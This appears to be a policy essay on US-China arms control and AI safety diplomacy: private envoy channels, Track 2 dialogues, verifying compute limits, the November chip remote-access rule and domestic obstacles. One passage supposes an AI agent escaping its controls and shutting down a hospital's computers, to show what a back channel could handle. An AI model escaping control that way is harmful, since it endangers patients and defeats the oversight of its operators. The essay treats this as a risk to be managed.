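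The declaration did not mention negotiations to reduce the three arsenals, which Trump has wanted since his first term. China still rejects three-way reductions, saying it has far fewer weapons. New START had expired in February, so no treaty limited American or Russian strategic forces, and the declaration did nothing to replace it. Putin acknowledged that the text set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, called the sentence on nuclear war positive but said governments needed to act on disarmament.

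The promise of a dialogue is a small step for Beijing, which had suspended its nuclear talks with Washington in 2024. Wang Yi said the three countries would stay in touch at the working level, but it is unclear whether he meant nuclear experts. Because no date or delegation has been named, China can delay the talks without formally refusing them.

Britain and France, which had endorsed the same sentence in 2022, did not take part this time. European governments were angrier about Ukraine, which the declaration did not mention, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that "a Yalta format will not bring peace". Leaving out Britain and France could also make nuclear talks harder. If Moscow again demands that their missiles be counted, as it did for much of the Cold War, three-way talks would have to deal with the weapons of two governments that are not taking part.

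## Whether private channels or leaders' deals can limit AI

In October 2023 Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison urged Biden and Xi to discuss the dangers of AI privately at their meeting the following month. Their essay in *Foreign Affairs*, *The Path to AI Arms Control*, also proposed an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists. They saw limits to the comparison with nuclear weapons because private companies, rather than governments, were leading AI development. Three years later the two countries have an official dialogue and a planned incident channel. Neither government has disclosed any back channel on AI.

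### What a private channel could offer

Talks between Washington and Beijing often stop over something unrelated. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites pullbacks after the NATO bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the collision of an American spy plane with a Chinese jet in 2001 and the House speaker's visit to Taiwan in 2022. A government that suspends talks usually wants the public to see its anger, so it has less reason to suspend secret ones. For example, Dobrynin kept meeting Kissinger in May 1972 while the United States was mining Haiphong harbour. An envoy with no responsibility for tariffs or chips could keep AI safety separate from both, which is difficult for Bessent and He.

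The envoys could also be franker. Suppose an AI agent built by a Chinese company escapes its controls and shuts down an American hospital's computers. If Beijing admits this officially, it can expect sanctions and congressional hearings. A trusted envoy could say privately that the agent was Chinese and that nobody had ordered an attack, and could explain how to stop the agent. The envoys could also discuss which uses of AI each government would treat as an act of war, such as an automated intrusion into the networks that warn of missile launches. A private warning leaves a government more room than a public red line, which puts pressure on it to react whenever someone crosses the line.

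Leader-level talks also give access to Xi, who can give orders to the army and the ministries that oversee technology. The Foreign Ministry official who led the Chinese delegation at Geneva in 2024 could not commit any of them. Trump made a similar point on the television programme *60 Minutes* on 8 November. According to Lautier, in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, he said that whatever Xi says is law in China, and that his own word is strong but not quite at that level.

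The United States and China have some reason to cooperate even without trust. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), a commentary published before the Beijing summit, pointed out that American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon match them. Criminals could misuse either country's models anywhere. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials also argue that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That prospect, however, gives a Chinese envoy a reason to say little.

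### What the envoys would not know

The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the weaknesses of the official talks. A secret channel would make this worse. The specialists Kissinger left out in 1972 worked for his own government, but many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for competing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. An envoy who consulted one company would have to trust it not to exploit what it learned, and consulting all of them would soon expose the secret.

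Without specialists, the envoys could easily agree on a number that each side understood differently. An H100, an Nvidia chip that companies use to train AI models, performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a limit on computing power specified only operations per second, one government could count each chip as twice as powerful as the other did. American export rules avoid this by multiplying the operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits, which gives about 16,000 in both cases. An envoy unfamiliar with the subject might not think to ask about the number of bits, just as Kissinger did not work out how much a silo's volume could grow.

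Limits on training would also be hard to verify. Suppose the two governments banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that American regulators have used. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 of them would take about a month to reach the limit (10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds). With 10,000 chips, the run would take nine or ten months. A site with 100,000 chips needs more than 100 megawatts of power, so satellites would probably find it, but they could not show whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need records of what the chips were doing, which could expose commercial and military secrets.

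A fixed limit would also weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computation. One shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on a large scale, probably with their government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless.

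Each government also suspects the other's motives. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029, but thinks Beijing may see such proposals as a covert way to contain China. Kimmel compares this attitude to Beijing's refusal to negotiate nuclear limits while it is behind. Many Americans, meanwhile, fear that China will take the lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down for safety, but wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. Private assurances are unlikely to settle such fears, because nobody outside the channel could check them.

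### Who could carry it

Bessent and He are the obvious candidates because they already run the official dialogue, but they would bring the trade disputes with them, and neither is a technical specialist. Bessent also helps direct American chip policy, and he told CNBC in November that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times.

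National security advisers are better placed to discuss cyberattacks and military AI. Wang Yi, Sullivan's former counterpart, is still China's senior diplomat, but he does not command the army. In 2023 the army did not take the American defence secretary's call. Talks on military AI would need someone with the authority of the Central Military Commission.

Government AI institutes have the technical knowledge that such envoys lack. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests advanced models. China's, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities and laboratories for exchanges with foreign institutes. Neither can make commitments for its government. The American centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which issues the chip controls, so Chinese engineers may hesitate to explain their models to it. The institutes' staff would be more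 useful as advisers to a political envoy, as Einhorn was to Burns in Oman.

Track 2 groups cannot commit anyone either, but they have the most experience. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the talks' survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust", and argues that they could explore new problems before either government had settled its position. Kimmel cites a count of 12 such dialogues on AI between China and the West. In August, Chinese and U.S. officials and scholars met in Beijing for Track 1.5 talks with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI,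 trade cooperation* (2026).

Participants say Track 2 talks have had some influence on their governments. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that American officials used Track 2 meetings to float ideas for restoring military talks after 2022, including the level and topics of those talks (KPBS, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, 2026). They then negotiated the details formally, and Biden and Xi approved the result at Woodside. In the same report, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, went further and said the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons "was only possible" because of years of quiet Track 2 talks. Beran's account is easier to accept because she describes what the officials did with the ideas. Shanahan took part in such talks and has reason to rate them highly, and by 2024 the American government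 already had a policy to offer China. The talks may still have helped Chinese officials understand what the United States was asking them to accept.

The groups' written proposals are mostly about communication. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025), from a meeting in Beijing, covers chips, AI and more contact between the two governments on the digital economy. NCAFP (2026), an American foreign policy organisation, proposes high-level channels for incidents involving AI, cyberspace, space and ships, and wants them to "survive political transitions". A channel that depended on two presidents' friendship would not meet that condition. According to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump's term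 ends in January 2029.

### The chip rules of 16 November

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in other countries' data centres. On 16 November, as Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. It was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers will need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a China-based company access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is equivalent to 750 Nvidia H100s (at about 16,000 units each), or about 330 of Nvidia's more powerful chips. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts serving such a company. Most exports of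 advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil will need licences too.

Much depends on enforcement. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips.

Beijing immediately complained that the rule broke promises made at leader level. The Foreign Ministry said it ran counter to "the common understandings reached by the two sides" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The Commerce Ministry said it departed from the consensus of the two heads of state, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry identified the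 promise. Washington had kept chip controls out of the September talks on AI, and neither government has published an American promise to stop tightening them. Trump may have given Xi a private assurance, or Beijing may think that new restrictions violate the spirit of the trade truce.

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule therefore does not appear to be the work of one department ignoring the president. Bessent runs the Treasury, so the official in charge of the AI dialogue with China also directed the rule that China says violates the leaders' understandings. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was being patient because American agencies have "different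 practices". When CNBC asked Bessent about differences within the cabinet, he said everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

Earlier, the presidents' relationship does seem to have restrained a department. Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of being slow to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Trump suggested Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. That restraint ended after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. In VOA's *US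 moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Rush Doshi, a China official under Biden, attributes the rule to this scandal. The episode is therefore only weak evidence that departments disobey leaders, and better evidence that a leader may abandon an unwritten understanding when domestic politics change.

China did not retaliate immediately. On 24 November it extended until 10 January its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* quotes Zhao Minghao of Fudan University, who thought Beijing was keeping the dispute separate from the truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch". If he is right, the two governments can quarrel over chips without breaking off everything else. It is less clear that the AI talks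 are protected. Before Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the quarrel might affect the first dialogue on safety.

### Who would have to agree at home

Trump could make a political commitment on AI without a Senate vote, but Congress could still make it hard to keep. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would write controls on rented computing power into law. Senators have proposed reviewing licences for chip sales to China and tracking chips after export. Trump can withdraw the November rule as a concession to Xi, but he could not withdraw a statute. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying "our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole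 China Was Exploiting* (2026)). If China demands access to chips in return for limits on AI, legislators like him will oppose the deal.

Democrats won the midterm elections in November and will have more power in Congress from January. Some of them want far stricter limits on AI than either president has discussed. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She might support an agreement with China that slowed American companies, but it is unclear how many of her colleagues would.

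The companies have an informal veto because they control the models. On 3 December, White House officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates under a voluntary accord signed in September. According to the Singapore broadcaster CNA (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. An incident channel would need companies to notice when a model enters a computer system unexpectedly, and these controls should help them do so. But the milestones the White House listed do not include reporting such incidents to the government.

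In China, the ministries, the army and the companies all have interests at stake, but none can openly outvote Xi. He has his own reasons to be careful. Most observers expect him to win a fourth term at the 2027 party congress, and he wants stable relations with Washington until then. He is also still purging senior officials, and on 24 November investigators opened a case against a fourth member of the Politburo. The purges suggest he can overrule almost anyone, but frightened subordinates may also hide problems from him. In 1990, Soviet generals may have withheld information from their own negotiator on conventional forces. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times (2026) after the Shenzhen summit that working teams now had to communicate better to put the leaders' understandings into practice.

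Kimmel gives an example of a personal promise by Xi that did not last. When Xi visited Washington in 2015, he and President Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support stealing trade secrets through computer networks to help its companies. The agreement applied only to theft intended to give companies an advantage, and neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

### Trump on guardrails

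Trump has said different things about AI rules to different audiences. In September he told Huang by telephone, in front of a conference audience, that fears of AI taking over were a "hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. That month he also conceded that some regulation was necessary, without giving specifics, and said winning the race would help deal with the risks (ABC7 Los Angeles' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026)). After the midterms he told *60 Minutes* that he did not "mind guardrails" and would work with Democrats on them, as long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* notes that he did not make clear what he would accept.

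Eleven days later, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", in VOA's transcription. Business Standard reported the word as "robust", which would rule out much more. If he said "globalist", his position is fairly consistent, because he objects to international rules and to American rules that China does not share. He is wrong that China has no rules, since Chinese companies must register chatbots with the government before offering them to the public. But matching safeguards in both countries would address his objection to one-sided rules better than an American law alone. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said he called for cooperation on "super intelligence" in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

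### What leaders could deliver alone

| Possible agreement | Who could deliver it | What it would still lack or need |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration on human control of weapons | The two presidents | Definitions and any means of checking |
| Notices of serious incidents | The presidents, through their officials | Prompt reports from companies |
| Parallel restraint by armies and spy agencies | Each president separately | Proof that the other has followed |
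| Shared methods for testing models | AI institutes and companies | Protection for secrets |
| Limits on training or computing power | Experts, companies and inspectors | Access to data centres, and probably new laws |

The presidents could agree on a declaration in an afternoon, and they could order their officials to share news of AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test messages would at least show whether the other side responds.

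Parallel restraint would follow the example of the nuclear withdrawals of 1991. Each president could order his own forces not to use AI agents against the other's nuclear command systems. As in 1991, this is easiest when the side that goes first loses little if the other does not follow. A pause in training would be harder to arrange this way, because the most advanced American models belong to companies, and a company that stopped alone could lose its lead within months. Trump would need the companies' consent or a law. Xi could probably just order Chinese companies to stop, but Americans would have to trust that he had done so.

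Shared testing would need engineers from both countries but no inspections, so it could start soon. For example, the two sides could compare how they test whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, without exchanging the models. They would have to be careful, since a developer can also use a good test to learn which dangerous abilities a model still lacks.

A verified limit on training would require much more. The November rule gives some idea of the work involved. Under it, data centres are expected to check who owns their customers, and suppliers are expected to keep records of those checks. A treaty could use similar records to show who was using large amounts of computing power, but China and the United States would both have to open their data centres to inspection. So far Washington has built its chip-tracking system to keep chips from China, so Beijing would have good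 reason to distrust inspectors who used it. Leaders could order their officials to design a neutral system, and probably only Xi could let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, but neither president could settle in private what the inspectors would measure.
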